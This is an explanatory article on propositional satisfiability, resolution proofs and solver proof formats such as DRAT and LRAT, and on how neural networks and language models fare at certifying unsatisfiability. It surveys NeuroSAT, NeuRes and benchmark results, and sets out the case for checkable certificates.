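# Neural provers that output checkable resolution proofs

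## Satisfiability, resolution proofs and the formats in which solvers write them

A neural prover for propositional logic is a neural network that reads a logical formula and writes a step-by-step proof about whether any choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Deciding this is called the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), and conventional programs called SAT solvers do it very well. Most networks trained on SAT give only a verdict, satisfiable or unsatisfiable, with nothing to check. A few also produce a certificate, which is data that a small conventional program (a checker) can use to confirm the verdict. The main example is NeuRes (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability*), which was trained to output either values that make the formula true or a resolution proof that no such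 values exist.

### Formulas, clauses and solvers

A variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x or not-x. A clause joins literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of its literals is true. Solvers read formulas in conjunctive normal form, which joins clauses with "and", so a formula is true only if all its clauses are true. An assignment gives each variable a value. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. An important case is the empty clause, which has no literals. No assignment can make it true, so any formula that contains it is unsatisfiable.

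The restriction to clauses is a minor limitation, because a standard translation turns any propositional formula into this form in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. The result is satisfiable exactly when the original formula is.

Four clauses over two variables make a small unsatisfiable formula:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
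4. not-x or not-y

The two variables have only four possible assignments, and each makes exactly one clause false. For instance, setting both variables to false makes clause 1 false, and setting both to true makes clause 4 false. Deleting any one clause makes the formula satisfiable.

Real formulas are larger. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (Baek, Carneiro and Heule, 2021) lists hardware verification, planning and combinatorics among the uses of SAT solvers, and notes that modern solvers can often handle millions of variables and clauses. *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning*, by Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, who organised a 2025 seminar on the subject, adds that industrial verification relies on automated reasoning tools for the control systems of trains and airplanes. In planning, a satisfying assignment is the plan. An engineer who has encoded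 "this circuit misbehaves" as a formula hopes instead for "unsatisfiable", because a satisfying assignment is a bug. The verdict that engineers most want to rely on is therefore often the one that comes with no assignment to inspect.

### The resolution rule

Resolution is a single rule. From two clauses "C or x" and "D or not-x", where C and D stand for whatever other literals the clauses have, it derives "C or D", called the resolvent.

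The rule is sound because any assignment that satisfies both starting clauses also satisfies "C or D". If x is false, the first clause can be true only if C is true, and if x is true, the second can be true only if D is true. Now suppose that a chain of such steps ends in the empty clause. An assignment that satisfied the original formula would satisfy every clause in the chain, including the empty one, which no assignment can satisfy. Such a chain is called a refutation, and it proves that the original formula is unsatisfiable.

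The four-clause formula has a refutation in three steps:

- Clause 5 is x. It comes from clauses 1 and 2, resolved on y (the result "x or x" is just x).
- Clause 6 is not-x. It comes from clauses 3 and 4, again resolved on y.
- Clause 7 is empty. It comes from clauses 5 and 6, resolved on x.

Resolution is also refutation-complete, meaning that every unsatisfiable formula has such a refutation. This can be proved by eliminating the variables one at a time. To eliminate x, we add every possible resolvent on x and then remove all clauses that mention x. Suppose some assignment to the other variables satisfies the remaining clauses. Write the removed clauses that contained x as "Ai or x" and those that contained not-x as "Bj or not-x". If some Ai and some Bj were both false, their resolvent would be false too, but the assignment satisfies every resolvent. So either all the A's are true, and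 setting x to false satisfies the removed clauses, or all the B's are true, and setting x to true does. Eliminating a variable therefore never turns an unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one. Once no variables remain, an unsatisfiable formula must have been reduced to the empty clause.

The name includes the word "refutation" because resolution can always derive a contradiction if there is one, but can't derive every clause that follows from the ones it is given. For example, it can't derive "x or y" from the single clause x. The proof above gives no useful limit on the length of a refutation, since each elimination can multiply the number of clauses, and some formulas need extremely long refutations.

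### Why one verdict is easier to certify than the other

A satisfying assignment is a nearly ideal certificate because it has only one value per variable and a checker can verify it by reading through the clauses once, looking for a true literal in each. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, compare this to Sudoku, where filling in the grid may be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

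No single assignment can show that a formula is unsatisfiable. A table listing every assignment with a clause it violates would prove it, but with forty variables the table would have more than a trillion rows. A resolution refutation is often far shorter. However, no known kind of certificate is short for every unsatisfiable formula, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean polynomial in the size of the question. Whether a formula is satisfiable is a question in NP. The class coNP instead requires such a certificate for every "no", and it includes the question of whether a formula is unsatisfiable. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, which means that any question in NP can be translated quickly into a SAT formula. If every unsatisfiable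 formula had a short, quickly checkable certificate, then so would every "yes" in coNP, and the two classes would be the same.

*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) states a result that goes back to 1979: a proof system in which every always-true formula has a polynomially long proof exists if and only if NP = coNP. Because a formula is always true exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable, the same result applies to refutations of unsatisfiable formulas. A proof system here is any method of checking proofs that runs in polynomial time and never accepts a proof of something false, and resolution is a weak example. Mathematicians have proved that certain formulas need exponentially long refutations in resolution, but they don't know whether some other proof system has polynomially long proofs of every always-true formula. According to *Proof Complexity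 of Linear Logics* (2026), no known technique can show that some formulas need long proofs even in the Frege system, the ordinary textbook system for propositional logic.

A proof that NP and coNP differ would also show that P and NP differ, where P is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without any certificate. In April 2026 *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) gave this as the reason not to expect an answer soon. That expectation may now be wrong. On November 24, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had the previous day released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson as saying he felt for the first time that a proof of P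 ≠ NP "is not far". Whether P and NP differ was still an open question as of November 28. An answer would not directly change what a solver has to do with a given formula, since these are statements about worst cases.

### How solvers find refutations

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. The solver picks a variable and gives it a trial value, called a decision. Then it looks for clauses in which all literals but one are false. The remaining literal must be true, so the solver sets it and records the clause as the reason. This step, unit propagation, repeats until nothing more follows or until some clause has only false literals, which is a conflict. If there is no conflict, the solver makes another decision. After a conflict, the solver works out which assignments caused it, adds a new clause that rules out that combination, undoes recent assignments and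 continues. If every variable gets a value without conflict, the formula is satisfiable. If a conflict arises when no decisions are in force, the formula is unsatisfiable.

The new clauses, called learned clauses, all follow by resolution. The solver starts from the clause that has just become false. It finds the literal in that clause that propagation made false most recently, and resolves the clause with the recorded reason for that setting. The resulting clause also has only false literals, so the solver repeats the step, working through its settings in reverse order. It usually stops when the clause contains just one literal from the latest round of decisions. Van Gelder's *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* builds on a proof by Beame and colleagues to show that this reverse order always works, and that a conflict involving n clauses takes exactly n − 1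 resolutions.

Suppose the solver starts on the four-clause formula by setting x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. Resolving clause 2 with clause 1, the reason for y, gives the learned clause x. The solver withdraws its decision, and the learned clause now forces x to be true. Clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. Resolving clause 4 with clause 3 gives not-x, and resolving not-x with the learned clause gives the empty clause, which ends the run. The solver has found the same three resolutions as before, this time by search.

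The order of the resolutions can greatly affect the size of a proof. An older proof-writing tool for the solver zChaff chose the highest-numbered variable at each step, which is essentially arbitrary. Van Gelder constructed conflicts on which this choice leads to 2(2^h − 1) resolutions, where h is the length of the longest chain of reasons behind the conflict, so the proof roughly doubles with each extra link. On the benchmark barrel7, a correct order cut the proof from 2,754 million literals to 5 million. The excess came entirely from how the tool turned the solver's search into a proof.

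### What goes into the proof file

The most direct way to record a refutation is to write out every resolution. In Van Gelder's format, each record contains its own number, the variable resolved on, the numbers of the two parent clauses and the full text of the resulting clause. A checker applies the definition of the resolution rule to one record at a time. It needs only a few storage registers, and Van Gelder considers writing it an undergraduate exercise. However, the files are large because they include every intermediate clause derived on the way to each learned clause.

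For each learned clause, a resolution trace lists only the ID numbers of the earlier clauses to resolve, in order. The checker has to rebuild the learned clauses and keep them in memory.

In the reverse unit propagation (RUP) format, the solver writes the learned clauses without recording how it derived them. To check a clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and runs unit propagation on the formula and the clauses accepted so far. If this ends in a conflict, the clause follows, since no assignment can satisfy the earlier clauses and make the new clause false. Every clause that CDCL learns passes this test. Solver developers like the format because the solver already has each learned clause in memory and only needs to print it.

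DRAT, which the solver community adopted as its standard, extends RUP in two ways. First, the solver may record that it has deleted a clause (the "D" in the name), which keeps the checker's working set small. Deletions need no justification, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Second, DRAT allows a kind of step that goes beyond resolution, called RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology). A RAT step adds a clause "l or C", where l is a single literal, if for every existing clause "not-l or D" the resolvent "C or D" passes the RUP test. The new clause need not follow from the formula, but adding it keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable, which is all a refutation needs. To see why, suppose an assignment satisfies the formula but makes both l and C false. Since every "C or D" holds, every D must be true, so switching l to true satisfies the new clause without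 making any existing clause false.

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, introduced LRAT to spare the checker its search. Each line carries hints, namely the numbers of the clauses that matter for the propagation, in the order in which they matter. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses the four-clause formula to show how this works. With x written as 1, y as 2 and a minus sign for "not", the LRAT proof is two lines long:

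```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

In the first line, 5 is the new clause's number, 1 is its only literal (x), 0 ends the clause, and the hints are clauses 1 and 2. The checker assumes that x is false, finds that clause 1 forces y to be true, and finds that clause 2 is then false. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 forces x, clause 3 forces y, and clause 4 is then false, which completes the check. Reading the hints backwards also gives the resolutions, because clause 4 with clause 3 gives not-x, and not-x with clause 5 gives the empty clause. The two lines therefore contain the three steps of the plain refutation.

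| Format | The example in that format | What the checker must do | Size or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | three records, each with two parents and the resulting clause | apply the rule to each record | largest: up to 1,611 GB in Van Gelder's tests |
| Resolution trace | 5: 2, 1; then 6: 4, 3, 5 | rebuild and store the learned clauses | often 1% of the full proof or less |
| RUP | x; then the empty clause | search for the propagations | typically 5% of the full proof |
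| DRAT | the same two clauses, plus any deletions | search for the propagations, and test RAT steps | checking takes about twice the solving time |
| LRAT | the two lines above | follow the hints | longer lines than DRAT; checking time negligible |

The percentages come from one solver, zChaff, on 27 benchmarks, and they vary a lot. On the largest, the full proof had 9.1 billion literals, the RUP version 87 million, and the trace 16 million clause numbers. With another solver, BooleForce, the ranking of clauses and clause numbers turned round. Van Gelder had it write a trace containing both on twelve competition formulas, and the clauses alone usually took up only about a tenth of the file. Most of the content described how to derive each clause. (BooleForce matters here for another reason, since Ghanem and colleagues used it to produce the proofs on which they trained NeuRes.)

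Leaving out the derivations saves space, but a program that expands the proof must then find them again. Van Gelder expanded the twelve BooleForce proofs into full resolution proofs twice, once from the traces and once from the bare clauses. The program that used the clause numbers in the traces needed 44 minutes of processor time in all. The program that started from the bare clauses needed 2,735 minutes and ran out of memory on one formula. Its derivations were also much longer. The record proof of 1,611 GB came from a RUP file of about 50 MB, while the trace of the same run expanded to only 27 GB. The comparison isn't quite fair, as the paper admits, because the slower program was an unoptimised prototype and the faster one was tuned to BooleForce's output. Still, two proofs built from the same run differed in length by a factor of sixty, so the length of a resolution proof depends heavily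 on which steps the program picks, as well as on the formula.

DRAT has the same drawback, and Baek and colleagues report that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem did. The standard remedy has two stages. First, a fast program that nobody has to trust checks the DRAT proof, drops the lines that aren't needed to derive the empty clause, and writes an LRAT version. Then a second checker, small enough for its developers to prove correct, reads the LRAT file. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two such checkers, using the proof assistants Coq and ACL2. If the first program makes a mistake, at worst the second one rejects the proof. This matters because solvers and some checkers have had bugs.

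In 2016 Cruz-Filipe and colleagues expected that a solver would need much more time and memory to write LRAT directly. Five years later, Baek and colleagues proposed FRAT, a compromise format in which the solver writes the hints it can easily produce and a later program fills in the rest. FRAT cut the median time for producing the LRAT file by more than 84% compared with starting from DRAT. The solver CaDiCaL later began writing LRAT directly, in version 1.7.0. *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer-assisted proof that any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, include the corners of an empty hexagon, used this direct output. A verified checker read it while the solver was still running, which added little overhead and left no large files to store.

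NeuRes uses none of the compact formats. At each step the network picks two clauses and a conventional routine adds their resolvent, so its output is a plain resolution proof with every intermediate clause in it. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues call such proofs easy to validate but difficult to produce from modern solvers, whereas NeuRes produces them directly. Writing each resolution separately has a drawback, which Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) measured in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* for a cryptographic protocol that proves a refutation exists without revealing its contents. Within 32 GB of memory, the protocol could certify 220 of 510 proofs when it treated every resolution as a separate step, and 281 when it kept the longer chains whole. Storage is no obstacle for the formulas on which Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes, which have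 between 10 and 40 variables. Proof length still matters, because the network has to choose a pair of clauses for every resolution.

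## Learned solvers that answer only yes or no

NeuroSAT, one of the earliest neural networks trained on SAT, outputs only whether a formula is satisfiable. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained it on millions of random formulas, each labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Ghanem and colleagues later compared NeuRes with NeuroSAT.

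### The graph and the vote

NeuroSAT is a message-passing network, meaning that it repeatedly updates a vector at each node of a graph using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. A formula's graph has one node for each literal and one for each clause. An edge joins each clause to each of its literals, and a different kind of edge joins each variable to its negation. The four-clause formula of the previous section has four literal nodes, four clause nodes, eight edges between clauses and literals, and two edges between opposite literals.

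The graph leaves out details that don't affect the answer. Renaming a formula's variables, reordering its clauses or swapping x with not-x throughout doesn't change whether it is satisfiable. NeuroSAT doesn't have to learn this from examples, as a network that read the formula as a string of symbols would, because the graph stays the same.

Every literal node starts with the same learned vector of 128 numbers, and every clause node starts with another. Each iteration then has two stages:

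1. A small neural network turns each literal's vector into a message to the clauses that contain it. Each clause adds up its messages and updates its vector.
2. Another small network turns each clause's vector into a message to its literals. Each literal adds up its messages and updates its vector, using the sum and the vector of its own negation.

After 26 iterations, a third small network converts each literal's vector into a single number, its vote. If y is the average vote, the network's probability for "satisfiable" is 1/(1 + e^−y), so the network answers "satisfiable" when the average is positive. Training adjusts the weights to fit these probabilities to the labels. All literals share the same weights, and so do all clauses, so the trained network can run on a formula of any size for any number of iterations.

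### Pairs that differ in one literal

A network can learn to label random formulas correctly without reasoning. In random 3-SAT, where every clause has three literals, formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable as the number of clauses per variable rises past about 4.27. This change is called the phase transition. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) point out in *Natural Language Satisfiability* that outside a narrow region around the transition, any program can score well by looking only at the ratio of clauses to variables.

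Selsam and colleagues designed the distribution SR(n) to block such shortcuts. Their generator adds random clauses over n variables one at a time. For each clause it draws a length (a little over four literals on average), picks that many different variables, and negates each with probability one half. After each addition it runs a conventional solver, Minisat, and it stops at the first clause that makes the formula unsatisfiable. It pairs this formula with a copy in which one literal of the last clause is negated. The copy is always satisfiable. Some assignment satisfied the formula before the last clause was added, and it must make every literal in that clause false, because otherwise the full formula would be satisfiable. Negating any one of those literals makes the clause true under the same assignment.

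The two formulas in a pair have the same number of variables and clauses, and the same clause lengths. With 40 variables, they have almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and they differ in only one literal. Selsam and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, on a plain encoding of the clauses, but could not get its accuracy above 50% even on its own training data. These formulas are easy for a conventional solver such as Minisat, which backjumps (undoes several decisions at once) fewer than ten times on average.

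### Where the assignments come from

After training on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, NeuroSAT gave the correct verdict for 85% of the formulas in SR(40). It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Since the test has equal numbers of both, these rates imply that about 95% of its "satisfiable" verdicts were correct, but only about 78% of its "unsatisfiable" verdicts were.

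The votes suggest a reason for the difference. For the first several iterations, nearly all literals vote weakly for "unsatisfiable". If the formula is satisfiable and the network succeeds, a few literals switch, then suddenly all of them vote strongly for "satisfiable" and the vectors settle. Otherwise, the weak vote for "unsatisfiable" continues for as long as the network runs. Selsam and colleagues conclude that NeuroSAT searches for a satisfying assignment and answers "satisfiable" only once it has found one.

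They could read the assignment out of the network, although the training had never asked for one. After the switch, the literal vectors form two clusters, one for the literals that the assignment makes true and one for those it makes false. A standard clustering method finds the two centres, c1 and c2. For each variable x, the decoder then compares two sums of squared distances:

- |x − c1|² + |not-x − c2|²
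- |x − c2|² + |not-x − c1|²

If the first sum is smaller, x belongs with c1 and its negation with c2; otherwise, the reverse. Nothing marks either cluster as "true", so the decoder tries each one as true and checks the resulting assignment against the clauses. This produced a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, nearly all of the 73% that the network had labelled correctly.

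The search also works beyond the training data. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of the satisfiable formulas in SR(200) when run for as many iterations as in training, and 25% when run for four times as many. Selsam and colleagues encoded colouring, clique and similar problems on small random graphs as SAT formulas, and decoded solutions for 85% of the 4,888 satisfiable ones. They concede that NeuroSAT is far less reliable than conventional solvers.

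An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no comparable evidence, because NeuroSAT gives it when it has not yet found a satisfying assignment. It got 27% of satisfiable formulas wrong, either because 26 iterations were not enough or because the search would never have worked on them. It is also hard to see how the vectors could encode a refutation, since a refutation usually contains many clauses that are not in the formula, and the network has no nodes for them.

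### Confidence, cores and explanations

Three other kinds of output can look like a certificate for "unsatisfiable", the simplest being a confidence score. If a network reports a probability of 0.99, a checker can't use that number to verify the answer. At best, the score reflects how often the network was right on similar formulas, and a user with a new kind of formula doesn't know whether it still applies.

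A predicted unsatisfiable core, meaning a subset of the clauses that is already unsatisfiable, is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. Selsam and colleagues trained the NeuroSAT architecture again on formulas that each contained one of three small planted contradictions, and called the result NeuroUNSAT. The smallest has three clauses: pigeon 1 is in the hole, pigeon 2 is in the hole, and they are not both in it. NeuroUNSAT gave the correct verdict on every test formula, with strong votes for "unsatisfiable". In 98% of cases, the literals of the planted core formed their own cluster.

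Confirming that the predicted core is unsatisfiable is another SAT problem. The largest planted core has nine clauses over six variables, so a program could try all 64 assignments. But a core can be as large as the whole formula, so checking it can be as hard as the original problem. The four-clause formula, for example, has no core smaller than itself, so predicting that core adds no information to the verdict. A core can make a refutation easier to find, and researchers have used predicted cores to guide solvers, but a checker can accept only the refutation.

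The third thing that can be mistaken for a proof is a fluent explanation, which large language models produce readily. *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned SAT formulas into 2,100 story puzzles and asked models for a verdict with reasons. GPT-4o then judged the reasoning behind each correct verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of the satisfiable puzzles, but GPT-4o accepted its reasoning on only 46.1%. DeepSeek R1 was right on 90.3% of the unsatisfiable puzzles, with accepted reasoning on 82.1%. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 examples and found GPT-4o's assessments correct in 93% of cases. That is accurate enough for comparing models, but a proof checker should never accept a false proof.

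A bad explanation can also look much like a good one. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) includes a long trace in which R1 works on a satisfiable formula with ten variables. The model picks frequent variables, derives consequences, runs into conflicts and backtracks, much as a solver would. It then concludes that "every path I try leads to a contradiction" and answers "unsatisfiable". But it had left part of the search tree unexplored and had drawn conclusions from clauses that were already satisfied, errors that a reader would have to redo the search to notice.

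### The conjecture that graph networks cannot certify unsatisfiability

Chen and Yang (2019), in *Graph Neural Reasoning May Fail in Certifying Boolean Unsatisfiability*, conjecture that NeuroSAT's weakness on unsatisfiable formulas is a general limit of message-passing networks rather than a result of how it was trained. They note that complete solvers, which can settle every formula given enough time, change the formula as they go, dropping clauses that their current decisions satisfy or adding learned ones. A message-passing network works on one fixed graph, so each literal receives messages from the same clauses in every iteration. Chen and Yang infer that the network can't simulate a complete solver.

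Chen and Yang argue that a graph network can simulate WalkSAT, a local search method that starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables. They write down update rules that would do this. A false clause gets a zero vector, each literal in a false clause gets a random message, and the literal with the largest message takes over the vector of its negation, which amounts to a flip. WalkSAT can find a satisfying assignment but can't show that none exists, however long it runs.

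They also cite some indirect evidence. NeuroSAT never becomes confident that a formula is unsatisfiable, and another group removed unsatisfiable formulas from its training data because they slowed training. In earlier work, graph networks did no better than guessing on 2QBF, a harder problem that requires handling unsatisfiable cases. A 2QBF formula is true if, for all values of one set of variables, some values of the other set satisfy it.

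The argument from the fixed graph is weaker than it looks, because a solver can ignore a clause without deleting it. The vector at a clause node could record that the clause is satisfied, and in principle such marks might be enough for backtracking search without clause learning. Learned clauses are a more serious obstacle, since a solver may need far more of them than the graph has nodes. The WalkSAT construction concerns what a network could compute, not what training produces. It also needs the largest message in the whole formula, which a node can't identify directly if it receives messages only from its neighbours. Chen and Yang say that they have not proved the conjecture and that they did not consider networks whose graph changes during a run. Their argument therefore doesn't cover NeuRes, which adds every resolvent to the formula it is working on.

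The conjecture has held up better as a description of what trained networks tend to do. *G4SATBench* (2023), a benchmark study of graph networks on SAT, compared them with local search and CDCL solvers and found that they came to resemble greedy local search but failed to learn the CDCL approach. NeuroUNSAT is a partial counterexample, since the same architecture did become confident about unsatisfiable formulas when the training data rewarded it. But it had only three contradictions to recognise. Selsam and colleagues suspect that it memorised them and report no evidence of a general procedure for proving unsatisfiability.

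Researchers have also proved a limit that affects both verdicts. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, give an example of two formulas with three variables. The first requires x = z, x ≠ y and y ≠ z, with each condition written as two clauses. Setting x and z to true and y to false satisfies it. The second replaces y ≠ z with y = z, which makes it unsatisfiable because x and y would both have to equal z and yet differ.

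In both formulas, every clause has two literals and every literal is in exactly two clauses. When NeuroSAT runs on them, all six literals start with the same vector and receive the same messages, so they still have the same vector after every iteration. The average vote is identical for the two formulas, so one of the verdicts must be wrong. Even on the satisfiable formula, there are no clusters from which to decode an assignment.

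The same thing happens with any two formulas that have the same number of variables, three literals in every clause and every literal in exactly three clauses, even though deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable is NP-complete. More elaborate graph networks keep a vector for each pair or larger group of nodes. Peltonen and Wattenhofer prove that for any fixed group size, there are still pairs of 3-SAT formulas, one satisfiable and one not, that these networks can't tell apart. Random formulas are mostly distinguishable, so the theorem doesn't explain NeuroSAT's errors on SR(40). But on some industrial and hand-crafted formulas from solver competitions, a standard graph network can't separate the literals well enough to predict any satisfying assignment.

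Recent research on graph networks doesn't always address the harder case, unsatisfiable formulas. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (October 2026) tests its model only on satisfiable formulas, where the task is to find a satisfying assignment.

### Language models and the two verdicts

Language models get no graph and no special training on SAT, so their errors need not follow the same pattern. Hazra and colleagues gave five of them random 3-SAT problems with at most ten variables and asked for a satisfying assignment, or "no" if there was none. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible assignments, which a short program can check exhaustively. Near the phase transition, accuracy still fell to about 10% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. The fifth model, R1, writes out a long search before answering, and it did better near the transition than the other four did on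 easy formulas. Those four also scored higher when a larger share of the possible assignments satisfied the formula, as one would expect from guessing.

Most models find "unsatisfiable" harder, but there are exceptions. Wei and colleagues report these accuracies on their hardest puzzles, which have 31 to 50 clauses:

| Model | Satisfiable puzzles | Unsatisfiable puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% |
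| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% |
| Average of 22 models | 67.3% | 39.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracies on satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles average exactly 50%, the same as random guessing. Its apparent skill on satisfiable puzzles comes from a tendency to answer "satisfiable". All five DeepSeek models in the study favour "unsatisfiable", including three small ones that score well below R1. Part of the gap in accuracy between the two verdicts therefore reflects which answer a model favours, so accuracy on one verdict alone is weak evidence of skill.

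Pairing formulas removes this problem, as it did for NeuroSAT. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, took unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas and made each satisfiable with a small edit, such as negating one literal. They counted how often a model got both formulas in a pair right. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right on half the formulas but none of the pairs, and random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right. With 25 or more variables, models without special training in reasoning typically got fewer than 20% of pairs right. GPT-5 got 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished.

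For comparison, NeuroSAT's accuracies on SR(40) imply that it got both members right in 69% to 73% of pairs. The formulas differ, and NeuroSAT had trained on millions like its test formulas, so this doesn't show that it reasons better. The newest model in these studies, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so the figures are probably a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, studied how the errors arise in smaller open models. Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas and 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. On the unsatisfiable ones, it typically proposed assignments and checked them, much like local search, then wrongly declared that one worked. On a set of unsatisfiable formulas where its accuracy was 13.3%, telling the model to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions raised accuracy to 85.0%. Just asking it to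 try again gave 10.0%.

The result is less clear than it looks, because every formula in that experiment was unsatisfiable. A prompt that just made the model more inclined to answer "unsatisfiable" would also have raised the score. The grading couldn't rule this out, since Sourav and Balwani required a solver-confirmed assignment for "satisfiable" but accepted "unsatisfiable" on the label alone.

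## The case for certificates, premise by premise

A network that writes refutations would give users something to check when it answers "unsatisfiable". The argument for building one has four premises:

1. A learned verdict is reliable only on average, and only on formulas like those in the training data.
2. Checking a certificate is easier than finding it.
3. The checker is small and independent of the prover.
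4. If the checker accepts a certificate, the claim is true, however the prover arrived at it.

If all four premises hold, a user who accepts only checked answers doesn't need to trust the network. Developers of conventional solvers have long made the same argument about their own programs, so most of the evidence comes from them.

### How often an accurate classifier is wrong

A classifier with high overall accuracy can still often be wrong when it answers "unsatisfiable", which is the answer that matters here. Suppose a classifier gives the right verdict on 99% of satisfiable formulas and 99% of unsatisfiable ones, and 1% of the formulas it receives are unsatisfiable. Out of 10,000 formulas, it correctly labels 99 of the 100 unsatisfiable ones, but it also labels 99 of the 9,900 satisfiable ones "unsatisfiable". Half of its 198 "unsatisfiable" answers are therefore wrong. If NeuroSAT had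 the same accuracies on this mix as on SR(40), only about one in 29 of its "unsatisfiable" answers would be right.

Errors also add up when an application needs many answers. If each answer is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 answers are all right is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Real errors probably cluster on similar formulas, which makes a run without errors more likely but means that a run with errors contains many.

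A better network would help, but to have a 99% chance of answering all 1,000 queries correctly, it could make only about one error in 100,000. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to see it answer about 300,000 formulas without a mistake, and the result would apply only to formulas from the same source.

Even the most accurate neural networks lack robustness, a related weakness that Komendantskaya (2025) describes in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*. A network is robust around an input if small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output. Without robustness, changes to an image that nobody can see may alter how a network classifies it. Networks can't learn robustness from training data alone, because the condition also covers inputs outside the data. SAT adds a further difficulty because a small change to a formula should sometimes reverse the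 verdict, as it does in SR(n) pairs, so a correct verdict on one formula is little evidence about similar formulas.

One could object that conventional solvers make mistakes too. Bjørner and colleagues call this the field's "dirty little secret", and Philipp found several new examples in 2026. He gave z3, a widely used solver for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and other theories, the problem of finding a set B that contains 0, is a subset of {0, 1, 2, 3}, and has four elements when joined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets these conditions, but z3 returns "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration. Another solver, clasp, reports that a logic program of two rules has no solution when it has two.

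The objection is correct, but it only gives users a reason to want certificates from conventional solvers as well. Certificates still matter more for neural provers, because a network's errors usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code that someone could correct. By contrast, Philipp reported the clasp defects on November 18, and the developers had fixed them by November 21.

### What checking costs

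Checking is simpler than proving because a checker doesn't have to choose the steps, but it isn't always much faster. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that checking generally takes about as long as solving, although LRAT checking is much faster. The competition allowed solvers 5,000 seconds per formula and checkers 45,000.

A checker can avoid a second run by working while the solver is still searching. Schreiber, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving*, did this with MallobSat, which runs many solver threads at once and lets them share learned clauses. Each thread sends every learned clause, with hints, to its own checker. When a thread imports a clause from another thread, its checker may not have the clauses needed to repeat the derivation. The checker that confirmed the clause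 therefore attaches a fingerprint, a 128-bit number computed from the clause, the formula and a key that only the trusted programs share. The receiving checker recomputes the fingerprint and rejects the clause if the numbers don't match.

On 1,216 processor cores with a 300-second limit, MallobSat solved 339 of 400 competition formulas without checking and 330 with it. The mean slowdown was 25.3%. Among formulas that took more than a second, it was 15.5% for unsatisfiable ones and 29.2% for satisfiable ones. Checking slows satisfiable formulas too because the checkers have to process every learned clause before the result is known. In a separate test on 48 cores, checking increased memory use by about 32%.

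Real-time checking leaves no proof file, so nobody else can check the result later. It also relies on the fingerprints being unique, although two different clauses could in principle have the same one. Schreiber and colleagues consider this too unlikely to matter unless someone is attacking the system.

The same solver entered the SAT Competition 2026 in two versions, which Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues call Quick and Safe in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (2026). Safe checks its reasoning in real time, and another small program then confirms the fingerprint of the final result. This guards against accidents such as a logging error that prints "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable formula. SAtRes, the research group behind the solver, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that Quick won the Parallel track, solving 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each,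 while Safe was "significantly weaker overall".

That gap includes both the overhead of checking and the loss of faster methods that the checkers can't yet handle. Quick used the solver Kissat and a chain of preprocessing programs, one of which exploits symmetries in the formula. Safe had to use CaDiCaL because its checkers need proofs with hints. The 25.3% is the better estimate of the overhead of checking alone, because it comes from a comparison in which both versions used CaDiCaL.

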